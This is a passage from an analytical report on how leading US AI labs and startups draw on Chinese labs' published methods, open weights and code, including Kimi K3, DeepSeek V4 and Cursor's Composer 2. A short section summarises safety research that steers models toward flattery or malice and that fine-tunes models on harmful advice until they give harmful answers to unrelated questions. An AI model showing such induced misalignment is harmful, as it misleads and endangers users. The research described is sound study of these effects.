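Alibaba's Qwen team tested a simple remedy. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that multiplies the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1:

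$$\mathbf{o}'_t = \text{Sigmoid}\left(W^{G}\mathbf{h}_t\right)\odot\mathbf{o}_t$$

Here **o**<sub>*t*</sub> is the output of the attention step, **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the token's hidden state, *W<sup>G</sup>* is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The model can close a head's gate when that head has nothing useful to add. The gate also makes attention more expressive, because without it the value matrix and the matrix that combines the heads directly follow each other and together can do no more than a single matrix.

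Gates have long been used in neural networks, and the paper's main contribution was its many careful comparisons. The researchers tested more than 30 variants on mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and dense models with 1.7 billion, using a dataset of 3.5 trillion tokens. Gates worked best directly after the attention step, where they improved benchmark scores, made training more stable, and cut the first token's share of attention from almost half to about 5%. Without these results, a lab would have had to guess where to put the gate or train dozens of models to find out.

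The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The award committee noted that only researchers with industrial-scale computing could have done the work. It commended the team for sharing the results when the field was becoming less open about language models.

DeepSeek dealt with the same side effect in another way in V4, with a method it credits partly to a 2025 publication by OpenAI. Each head *h* gets an extra trained number, *z'<sub>h</sub>*, in the bottom half of the softmax:

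$$s_{h,i,j} = \frac{e^{z_{h,i,j}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{h,i,k}} + e^{z'_h}}$$

If a head gives three earlier tokens a score of −2 each, an ordinary softmax gives each token a third of the weight, although none is relevant. When *z'<sub>h</sub>* is 2, the three weights add up to only 5%, and the head contributes almost nothing. A leader reading both papers can compare two tested remedies. This case also shows that methods still travel from leaders to followers.

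### Sparse attention

In 2025 DeepSeek introduced a form of sparse attention in which a small network, called the lightning indexer, quickly scores all the earlier tokens for each new token. The full attention step then uses only the tokens with the highest scores.

In V4, which came out in April 2026, DeepSeek combined this selection with compression. In some layers, the model merges each short run of neighbouring tokens into one entry, using a weighted average that it learns in training. The indexer then scores each compressed entry *s* for the current token *t*:

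$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{q}_{t,h}\cdot\mathbf{k}_s\right)$$

The vector **q**<sub>*t,h*</sub> is a small query for each indexer head *h*, **k**<sub>*s*</sub> is a small key for the compressed entry, *w<sub>t,h</sub>* is the head's weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In other layers, V4 compresses much more heavily and reads all the compressed entries. Because a token can't read its own block until the block is complete, all these layers also read the most recent tokens uncompressed.

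*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the settings for the smaller V4-Flash, which it used in its experiments. In 21 layers the indexer selects 512 entries, and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1. After a million tokens, a standard attention layer would compare the new token with all million entries. V4-Flash reads 512 entries in the first type of layer and about 7,800 in the second, plus the recent tokens. The indexer still has to scan every compressed entry, but DeepSeek reduces the computation by using 4-bit numbers for the scan.

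DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per generated token that V3.2 needed, even though it uses more parameters for each token. For V4-Flash the figure is 10%. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, so the savings didn't visibly harm quality. However, V4 also had a new optimizer and new connections between layers, which could have hidden a loss in quality.

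V4 also dropped multi-head latent attention. In its replacement, the compressed entries act as both keys and values, and all the heads share them, much as in Shazeer's 2019 multi-query attention. A leader that had rebuilt its models around DeepSeek's 2024 design would have copied a method that DeepSeek replaced two years later.

### What goes wrong in a large run

Failures are harder to learn about, since a developer gains little by publishing them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is a useful exception. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 chips and logged every interruption over 54 days of pre-training.

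| Interruptions over 54 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned, such as maintenance or changes to the settings | 47 |
| Unexpected | 419 |
| Total | 466 |

Training stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and faults in the chips and their memory caused more than half of the total. Six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Engineers had to intervene heavily only three times, because software detected most of the faults and restarted the run from a saved copy. The run was training more than 90% of the time.

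These numbers help other labs plan. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 160,000 similar chips would stop about every 20 minutes, so saving and restarting would have to take far less than that. Meta also found that chips ran 1% to 2% slower in the middle of the day, when it was hotter, and that the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips paused at once. The leaders have run clusters of this size and must have their own logs, so Meta's record is mostly useful to them as a benchmark for their own reliability. A company building its first large cluster could learn much more from it.

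Reports sometimes describe a failure to explain a new design. Ordinary models pass information from layer to layer by adding each layer's output to a running total. Hyper-connections, an earlier proposal, keep several running totals and mix them with trained matrices. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became numerically unstable when DeepSeek stacked many such layers. If each mixing step enlarged the signal by 10%, the signal would be about 300 times its original size after 60 layers. DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the numbers in each mixing matrix to be positive and every row and column to add up to one, so that mixing can't enlarge the signal. Without this report, another lab could easily have abandoned the idea or discovered the problem only in an expensive run.

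### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, may be the strongest scale test of 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Three-quarters of K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which belongs to a family called linear attention. As SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains, linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with one table of numbers, *S*, that stays the same size however long the text gets. In the simplest version, the model adds every new key and value to the table and looks up the result with a query:

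$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \mathbf{v}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{T}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_t = S_t\mathbf{q}_t$$

This version blurs old and new information together. An improved version first checks what the table already returns for the new key, and corrects the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\left(S_{t-1}\mathbf{k}_t - \mathbf{v}_t\right)\mathbf{k}_t^{T}$$

Suppose the table returns 5 for some key and the text now gives that key a value of 3. The simple version would then return 8, while the improved version with *β* set to 1 would return 3. Kimi Delta Attention also lets different parts of the table fade at different speeds, which gives the model information about how long ago something appeared in the text. K3 therefore needs no separate position encoding.

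A fixed-size table can't recall everything in a long text, so every fourth layer in K3 uses multi-head latent attention with a gate. Moonshot had tried this mix of layers in 2025 on Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi Linear used full attention in 7 of 27 layers and K3 in 24 of 93, almost the same share. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Moonshot had therefore published the same basic design at two sizes, the second nearly 60 times the first, and a leader could see that it still worked at the larger size.

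Moonshot also changed the running total between layers that DeepSeek had modified. In K3, each layer takes a weighted mix of earlier outputs, with learned weights. Mixing the outputs of all 93 layers would require too much traffic between chips, so K3 groups the layers into blocks and mixes the blocks' outputs. SemiAnalysis estimates that this method, called Attention Residuals, gives about the same benefit as 1.25x the computation. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

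Other parts of K3 build on methods that followers had already published. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out that V3 balances the load across its experts in fixed steps, so it reacts slowly when the load changes. K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, instead calculates the balancing biases directly from the distribution of the experts' scores. Moonshot also applies Muon to each attention head separately, as Zhipu had done to fix multi-head latent attention in GLM-5.

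Moonshot reported in its launch post (Kimi, 2026) that K3's design, with better training and data recipes, gave about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. If Attention Residuals account for 1.25x and the gains multiply, everything else accounts for 2x. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of that 2x came from the published design and how much from the data, so a leader that copied the whole design might get most of the 2.5x, or much less.

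The design also had a drawback that the launch post mentioned only briefly. Companies save money by storing what a model has computed for a prompt and reusing it when another request starts with the same text. With an ordinary KV cache, software can reuse any shared beginning, whereas with Kimi Delta Attention it can only resume from a point where it saved the whole table. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so in practice the memory does grow with length.

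Moonshot revised the design within four months. In August, SemiAnalysis had observed that every other leading open model had moved away from multi-head latent attention, which needs extra computation to read long prompts, and suspected that Moonshot would follow. In November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which replaced those 24 layers with a gated form of DeepSeek's sparse attention. In these layers, each query reads up to 2,048 earlier positions.

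### Why a leader still has to run its own tests

A report can describe a method exactly and still leave out what made it work. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* says Moonshot hadn't disclosed K3's training data and methods at launch. The technical report later described much of the training but, like most such reports, didn't include the data. A method may help a leader with different data less, or more.

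Developers may also tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with, because they know it better and a large gain makes a better paper. In DeepSeek's comparison of GRPO with PPO, careful tuning of PPO closed most of the gap. Most of the multipliers in this section come from the company that developed the method. Muon's is the best supported, because other researchers have tested it against AdamW on their own models.

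Results can also change with scale. Alibaba kept the router of its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model on AdamW because Muon made it unstable early in training. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the router in much smaller models. The difference may come from model size or router details, and a leader would have to run its own experiment to find out.

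Some methods suit only the hardware their developer had. DeepSeek dropped V3's limit on how many machines each token could use when it redesigned how V4 spreads work over its chips. Leaders train on different chips, including Google's own, and often on more of them, so a follower's best settings may not be best for them. But starting from the published settings may save them months.

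## Open weights and code as working material for US labs

With open weights, a lab can modify a finished model instead of building one from a published method, and with released code its engineers have less software to write. US companies have built products on followers' weights, used followers' models to produce training data, and run followers' code on their servers. Researchers at leading labs have also experimented on the weights. Most of the documented users are application companies, which adapt other developers' models for a particular kind of work.

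### What weights reveal and what they hide

Weights usually come with a configuration file and the code needed to run the model, so outsiders can check the exact design. The US startup Thinking Machines Lab released the open model Inkling in July 2026, and Raschka could see from its files that Inkling normalizes its token vectors in a separate step (*Inkling architecture benchmark notes*). File size also shows roughly how many bits each parameter uses. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives a size of 1.56 terabytes for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot must store most of them in a 4-bit format.

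Weights also let a lab measure how a model's behavior changes when the lab trains it further on private data, stores its numbers less precisely or removes a part. A technical report contains only the tests that the developer chose to run and publish. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. By February 2026 they had found about 244,000 fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data. They had also found another 270,000 adapters, small trained modules that attach to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Most of these models had few or no descendants of their own.

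Outsiders can't read the training data, the failed runs or the reasons for a setting from a model's weights. A developer may also release only the model from the last stage of training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, announces the release of post-trained checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after its final training. A company that starts from one gets the behavior Moonshot trained into it without seeing the examples Moonshot used.

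### Products built on followers' models

The best-documented US product of this kind is Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026 by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, as The Decoder noted in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), so it had good reason to want its own.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared three Chinese models as possible starting points: Zhipu's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Cursor tested their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a file through dozens of edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently it could serve them. Cursor chose K2.5 even though GLM-5 did better on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real work, so a model's finished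 performance was evidently not its main criterion for a base.

Cursor then trained K2.5 further in two stages, first continuing pre-training on a mixture of text that was mostly code. To check that this was worthwhile, it had tried the same recipe on a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder, with three different amounts of training. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards in the reinforcement learning that followed.

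The second stage was reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in a close copy of the software that Cursor's customers use. Cursor's algorithm was related to GRPO but, like Dr. GRPO, left out the division by the standard deviation. Cursor found that when every answer in a group is equally correct, this division greatly magnifies trivial differences between them.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
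|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |

These scores come from Cursor's own tests. On CursorBench, the extra training raised K2.5 from far behind the leaders' models to about their level. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, is less certain because Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 in its own software, almost the same as Composer 2's 73.7. The extra training may mainly have taught the model to do Cursor's kind of work with Cursor's tools.

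Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi K2.5 base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pre-training, which would be a different quantity. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share at 85%.

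Judging by these figures, Cursor probably saved less on computation than on the experiments, data and staff it takes to get a trillion-parameter model working at all. Moonshot reports pre-training K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Kimi K2, so the pre-training took about the same 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That would cost a little under $5 million at the prices and speeds DeepSeek reported for V3.

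Cursor's launch announcement presented Composer 2 as its own new model and didn't mention Moonshot. Soon afterwards, a developer noticed an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in the data Cursor's service returned. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot backed Cursor, saying Cursor had used the model under a commercial agreement through Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for others. Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

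Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, named its base model from the start. It announced Tenet in August 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 that it had trained further with Fireworks AI for long legal tasks. Fireworks AI's *Post training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work* reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as K3 on a part of Harvey's legal benchmark that Tenet hadn't trained on, though this is the companies' own result. K3 was already a strong base. According to Moonshot AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K3 passed 26.7% of the tasks in a version of the benchmark, compared with 14.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Harvey had previously sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that OpenAI is one of its backers.

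Companies that want an open model to build on now have few American options as strong as the Chinese ones. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026. Some US firms use these models without further training. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for instance, told the press it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026).

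Moonshot has tightened its licence terms as its models have improved. Willison quotes the Kimi K2 licence, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. The stricter K3 licence requires any company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. As worded, this would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the licence applies only to the weights and software, so the leaders can still use the methods in Moonshot's report without asking.

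A leader has little reason to build a product on K2.5 or K3, because it already has a stronger model. Application companies gain far more from the weights. The weights affect the leaders mostly through competition, because customers like Harvey can now do some of their work without the leaders' models.

### Followers' models as training material

Open models can also help train other models. A developer can have one write example answers, rewrite messy text or grade another model's attempts. Because the developer runs the model on its own chips, it can produce as many examples as it likes and save the model's probabilities for every token, which companies selling access to closed models rarely reveal in full.

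Meta may have used other labs' open models to train its successor to Llama. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, described a planned model codenamed Avocado and reported that Meta was considering keeping its weights closed and selling access. According to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, Bloomberg's sources said the team was training Avocado with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. The Decoder found the use of Qwen surprising because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had warned about Chinese censorship.

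The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from unnamed sources describing a model still in development, so it doesn't show what went into the finished one. The DIGITIMES article *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development* adds that Bloomberg couldn't establish which Qwen model Meta had used. It also says Meta drew on OpenAI's proprietary systems, which conflicts with The Decoder's account that Meta used gpt-oss, an open model.

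If the reports are right, Meta, itself a follower, learned from another follower and from two leaders' open models. Many Chinese developers had started from Llama a few years earlier, so the direction of influence between Meta and China had partly reversed.

Thinking Machines Lab is a clearer case because it disclosed its method. Raschka reports that the lab began post-training its Inkling model by having it imitate examples written by open models, including Kimi K2.5. Most of the later computation went into reinforcement learning, for which the lab collected more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling is a follower's model, and Willison quotes the lab as saying it "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Thinking Machines also runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that spring, before Inkling's release, that Tinker offered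 only open-weight models.

A leader could use followers' models in the same way, for example to get varied answers in Chinese. Outsiders would find this hard to prove. Wei and colleagues mention a method for tracing a model's undocumented descent from other models by measuring how its gradients respond to small changes, but it requires the model's weights, which leaders keep private. Followers' use of leaders' closed models for training material is better known and more disputed. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build K3, the Los Angeles Times reported.

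### Followers' code on other companies' servers

In early 2025 DeepSeek released several pieces of the software it used to train and run V3. FlashMLA contains fast routines for multi-head latent attention, DeepEP moves tokens between the chips that hold different experts, and DeepGEMM multiplies matrices in low precision. Developers have since built these tools into vLLM and SGLang, two free programs companies use to serve models to customers.

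Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked V4-Pro's performance on several kinds of chip from the day DeepSeek released it. Both vLLM and SGLang could run the model on Nvidia chips immediately. On Nvidia's B300, SGLang's output tripled in less than a week, partly because of a DeepGEMM routine that handles all the experts in one large job instead of a separate job for each. vLLM's developers also planned to add a second version of DeepEP. On Nvidia's B200, software improvements alone raised vLLM's output per unit of electricity by about 1.7 times in six weeks.

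AMD, whose chips compete with Nvidia's, had to write its own versions of DeepSeek routines such as FlashMLA. At first, V4-Pro produced only one or two tokens per second for each user on AMD's MI355X, too slow to be usable. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days. Google would have to do similar work to run DeepSeek's routines on its own chips, so the code is less useful to Google than to a lab that buys from Nvidia.

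Nvidia made a worse mistake in its own serving program, TensorRT-LLM. One routine assumed that a token's hidden state had 4,096 entries, but V4-Pro's has 7,168. A check blocked the mismatch, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the routine, so the program ran and produced wrong answers. Finding the cause took over a week, and SemiAnalysis wrote the fix.

Moonshot's main contribution to serving software is a way to split the work of answering a request between two groups of chips. One group reads the prompt, a step engineers call prefill, and sends the KV cache to the other group, which generates the answer, a step called decode. Prefill is mostly arithmetic, while decode is mostly loading the KV cache. If the same chips do both, one user's long prompt can delay the answers other users are waiting for.

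The split helps only if the cache can travel quickly. With a 10,000-token prompt and a connection that carries 50 gigabytes per second, Llama 3.1 405B's cache is 5.2 gigabytes and would take about 100 milliseconds to send. DeepSeek-V3's is about 0.7 gigabytes and would take about 14 milliseconds. A follower's attention design therefore makes this way of serving models much cheaper.

Microsoft researchers had described the split in 2023. In *Mooncake* (2024), Moonshot's engineers and researchers at Tsinghua University showed that it worked in a busy commercial service, where it let the Kimi chatbot handle 75% more requests. They also released the software that moves the cache, which both vLLM and SGLang can use. Nvidia's own tools for this are Dynamo and NIXL. Shan and colleagues used them with vLLM to serve V4-Pro on its release day, on a system that directly connects 72 chips. They got up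 to five times as much output as on a B200 system, which directly connects only eight, so part of the gain probably came from the faster links.

The known users of this software include some large labs, but the evidence that the leaders use it is weak. Shan and colleagues thank SGLang's maintainers, including Meta staff. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* lists SGLang and Dynamo as the software for running Inkling. When xAI released Grok 2's weights in 2025, it told users to run the model with SGLang. OpenAI supports the benchmark that Shan and colleagues run, but that doesn't show which software serves ChatGPT.

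Companies can reuse each other's code without copying a whole system. Cursor trained Composer 2 with DeepSeek's DeepEP library and kept the default of reserving 20 of each chip's processing units for communication, as DeepSeek did for V3. Cursor also took advantage of Kimi K2.5's multi-head latent attention when it divided long texts between chips. The chips exchange only short compressed vectors, and each chip then expands them into keys and values itself.

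Cursor has published improvements in return. It found that Nvidia's NVFP4 format made its reinforcement learning diverge, because a single scale covered a whole array of numbers and let information from later tokens leak into earlier ones. Cursor fixed this by giving each token its own scale. It described the fix in its report and released several of its low-precision routines, so the leading labs can now learn from an application company too.

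### Leading labs' experiments on other labs' models

Researchers at leading labs also use followers' models as test subjects, mainly for safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, looked for the internal patterns behind traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to invent facts. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, recorded its activations in both cases, and subtracted one average from the other:

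$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{with trait}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{without trait}}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The vector **v** marks the direction of the trait. Adding a multiple *α* of it to the model's activations **h** strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers also added the vector while training the models on data that would normally teach the trait. The models picked up less of the trait, apparently because the vector had already supplied the change that training would otherwise have made to their parameters. Experimenters can't do any of this through a chat window, because they have to read and change numbers inside the model.

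Google DeepMind staff also worked on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025), a study of why a model that learns one narrow bad habit can become harmful in general. The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on harmful advice in one area, such as medicine, and some versions then gave harmful answers to up to 40% of unrelated questions. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small enough for a student to study on one chip.

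The users here include leaders, but they benefit differently from Cursor and Harvey. Anthropic and Google have stronger models to sell, and for this research they need models that other scientists can examine and whose inner workings they can discuss without exposing those of their own models. Qwen2.5-7B has 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3, so a pattern found in it may not hold in a frontier model. Anthropic and Google can repeat the experiments on their own models and choose whether to publish the results.

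## What shows that leaders took up followers' methods

Outsiders can trace a product such as Cursor's Composer 2 back to the open weights it started from. A borrowed method is much harder to trace because customers don't see the model's design. The evidence on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore comes mostly from executives' remarks and the few models whose designs the companies have disclosed.

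### What would count as proof

To prove that a leader adopted a follower's method, an outsider would have to show that the leader didn't already have the method, that the follower published it, and that the leader then used it. Only the publication is easy to establish, since papers carry dates. The other two are hard to establish because the leader keeps its years of experiments and the design of its models private.

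DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA) in May 2024. If a former Anthropic engineer revealed that Claude uses it, that would still not show that Anthropic got the idea from DeepSeek, because Anthropic's researchers could have tried it in 2023 and told nobody. Ruling this out would require Anthropic's internal records from before the paper.

Open models make part of the chain visible, because anyone can read their designs from the released files. Most also come with a report that cites other work. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an American startup, cites DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's paper on balancing experts and the Qwen team's paper on gated attention. It also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. These citations show that Reflection's researchers read the follower labs' work, but not which of these methods they used.

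Matching details are better evidence of borrowing when the details are somewhat arbitrary. Many labs might decide to train in 8-bit numbers (FP8), but two labs are less likely to choose the same 1×128 scaling tiles by chance. Nvidia's FP8 baseline for its 4-bit experiments used the same tile and block sizes as DeepSeek's V3, which suggests that Nvidia took them from the V3 report. Nvidia could still have chosen them independently, since 128 is a convenient size for a chip.

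If a leader discloses a model that it designed after a follower's paper came out, and the model doesn't use the paper's method, then the leader either rejected the method for that model or never tried it.

### What executives said in early 2025

Mark Zuckerberg came closest to announcing that his company would adopt DeepSeek's methods. On Meta's earnings call of 29 January 2025, he said that DeepSeek had done a number of novel things "that we're still digesting" and that he hoped to build some of them into Meta's own technology (Oreskovic 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*, Fortune).

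In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's methods. The investors wanted to know whether Meta still needed to spend so much on data centres. He also argued that DeepSeek's success with an open model proved Meta right to release Llama openly, so admitting that Meta would borrow from DeepSeek helped his argument. But chief executives don't often tell shareholders that a much smaller rival has methods their company lacks, so the remark is fairly good evidence that Meta lacked some of them at the time. He didn't name the methods, and the remark doesn't show that Meta later used them.

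As quoted earlier, Dario Amodei wrote in his essay that US labs would soon apply whatever DeepSeek methods they hadn't already found, and that they would match its costs without copying. He considered V3 genuinely innovative in its handling of the KV cache and in pushing the mixture of experts method further than before. He didn't say whether Anthropic already had equivalents.

His claim about costs rests on a short calculation. If the cost of a given level of quality falls about fourfold a year, and V3 was about twofold behind the best US models, then ordinary progress would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than the US models of a year before:

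$$4 \times 2 = 8$$

In his view, V3 was no cheaper than this trend implied. If he is right, a leader whose training costs fell in 2025 may have copied nothing, and outsiders can't treat falling costs or prices as a sign that leaders adopted followers' methods.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wrote his essay because many people reacting to DeepSeek hadn't followed the field and misunderstood its falling costs. The essay argued for tighter controls on chip sales to China and against the idea that DeepSeek threatened companies like his. Both aims gave him reason to describe DeepSeek as skilled but not ahead of Anthropic. His praise for V3's engineering is stronger evidence than the rest of that description, because it did little to help Anthropic.

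Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more dismissive. NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China* reported that on 9 February 2025 he called DeepSeek's model probably the best work to come out of China but saw "no actual new scientific advance" in it. *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) reported that he told Bloomberg Television the next day that Google saw no "new silver bullet technologies". He also said Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models relative to its performance, but "We just don't talk about it very much."

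Hassabis and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because MLA and the FP8 recipe are engineering and can be useful without being scientific advances. Hassabis had a motive to play them down, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had announced $75 billion of capital spending the week before. His claim about efficiency is also hard to test, since Google doesn't publish the figures.

Patel and colleagues noted that Google released a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a month before DeepSeek released R1. It cost customers considerably less than R1, and Google was unlikely to be selling it at cost. Price is an imperfect guide to efficiency, because Google designs its own chips and can choose its profit margin, but the low price does suggest that Google had efficient methods of some kind before R1 came out.

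Patel and colleagues took nearly the opposite view from Hassabis on DeepSeek's methods. On 31 January, they wrote that DeepSeek had "unlocked innovations that leading labs have not yet been able to achieve", and they expected Western labs to copy any improvement it published "almost immediately". They also wrote that MLA had caught the attention of many leading US labs. As analysts, they had less reason than the executives to defend any one lab, but they named no sources for these claims. They made an exception for FP8, which they thought the leaders already used.

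None of the leaders' executives said that their company had taken a particular method from DeepSeek. Anthropic and Google each had a product to defend, and the statement by OpenAI's Mark Chen about R1 concerned independent discovery. The designs these companies disclosed are more reliable evidence than their executives' statements.

### Llama 4: similar to V3, but probably too early to copy it

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, a little over three months after DeepSeek's V3 report. VentureBeat presented it as the result of Meta rethinking its approach after DeepSeek's R1. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the company's first mixture-of-experts models. The largest that Meta released, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token.

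Llama 4 has two clear similarities to DeepSeek's V3. Meta trained the Llama 4 models in FP8, and Wolfe points out in *Llama 4* that they combine routed experts with a shared expert. DeepSeek had published that combination in January 2024.

But the two designs differ in how many experts each token uses. Each of Maverick's expert layers has 128 routed experts and sends a token to only one of them. V3 sends each token to eight out of 256, so it can combine them in far more ways. Using many small experts at once was the main idea of DeepSeekMoE, and Meta didn't take it up. Maverick also alternates dense layers with expert layers, while V3 has dense layers only at the bottom. VentureBeat traced Meta's approach to earlier models from OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer of open models, rather than to DeepSeek.

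The schedule also makes copying unlikely. Meta was still training a much larger model, Behemoth, which uses 288 billion parameters per token. Meta planned to train Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

$$6 \times (288 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations for Behemoth's pre-training. Meta used 32,000 chips and got 390 trillion operations per second from each. At that rate the run would have taken about 48 days without interruptions. Only 66 days passed between Zuckerberg's remark about "still digesting" DeepSeek's work and the launch. Copying DeepSeek after his remark would have left Meta 18 days to redesign the model, test the new design and post-train the result. Meta had also pre-trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, so it must have settled both designs at about the same time. Meta probably chose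 them before January, and it may have chosen them before it could read the V3 report.

Meta's use of FP8 isn't strong evidence either. Nvidia and others had published FP8 recipes in 2022, and Meta didn't say what tile sizes it used. The 390 trillion operations per second is about the rate that DeepSeek's figures imply for V3, which suggests that Meta's training software was about as efficient as DeepSeek's, on about 16 times as many chips. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. Outsiders therefore never got to examine the model behind Meta's main FP8 figures.

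Meta's reinforcement learning also resembled DeepSeek's in one respect. Meta reported that it improved Behemoth by filtering out training questions with "zero advantage". Under DeepSeek's GRPO, a model learns nothing from such questions. R1's paper had come out just over two months earlier, but Meta didn't name its algorithm, and any developer who compares rewards with an average would run into the same problem. Meta mentions DeepSeek in the announcement only as a rival whose scores Llama 4 matches with fewer active parameters.

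If DeepSeek's methods did reach Meta, they more likely went into the models that came after Llama 4.

### How the leaders' open models shrink the cache

OpenAI and Google have released open models since MLA came out, so outsiders can check whether those models use it. The table compares them with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

| Model | Released | Routed experts | Used per token | Shared expert | Main ways of shrinking the KV cache |
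|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 256 | 8 | Yes | MLA |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 128 | 1 | Yes | Not stated in Meta's announcement |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 128 | 4 | No | Grouped-query attention, short windows in half the layers |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 512 | 22 | Yes | Grouped-query attention, few attention layers |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2026 | 128 | 8 | Yes | Windows in most layers, keys that double as values |

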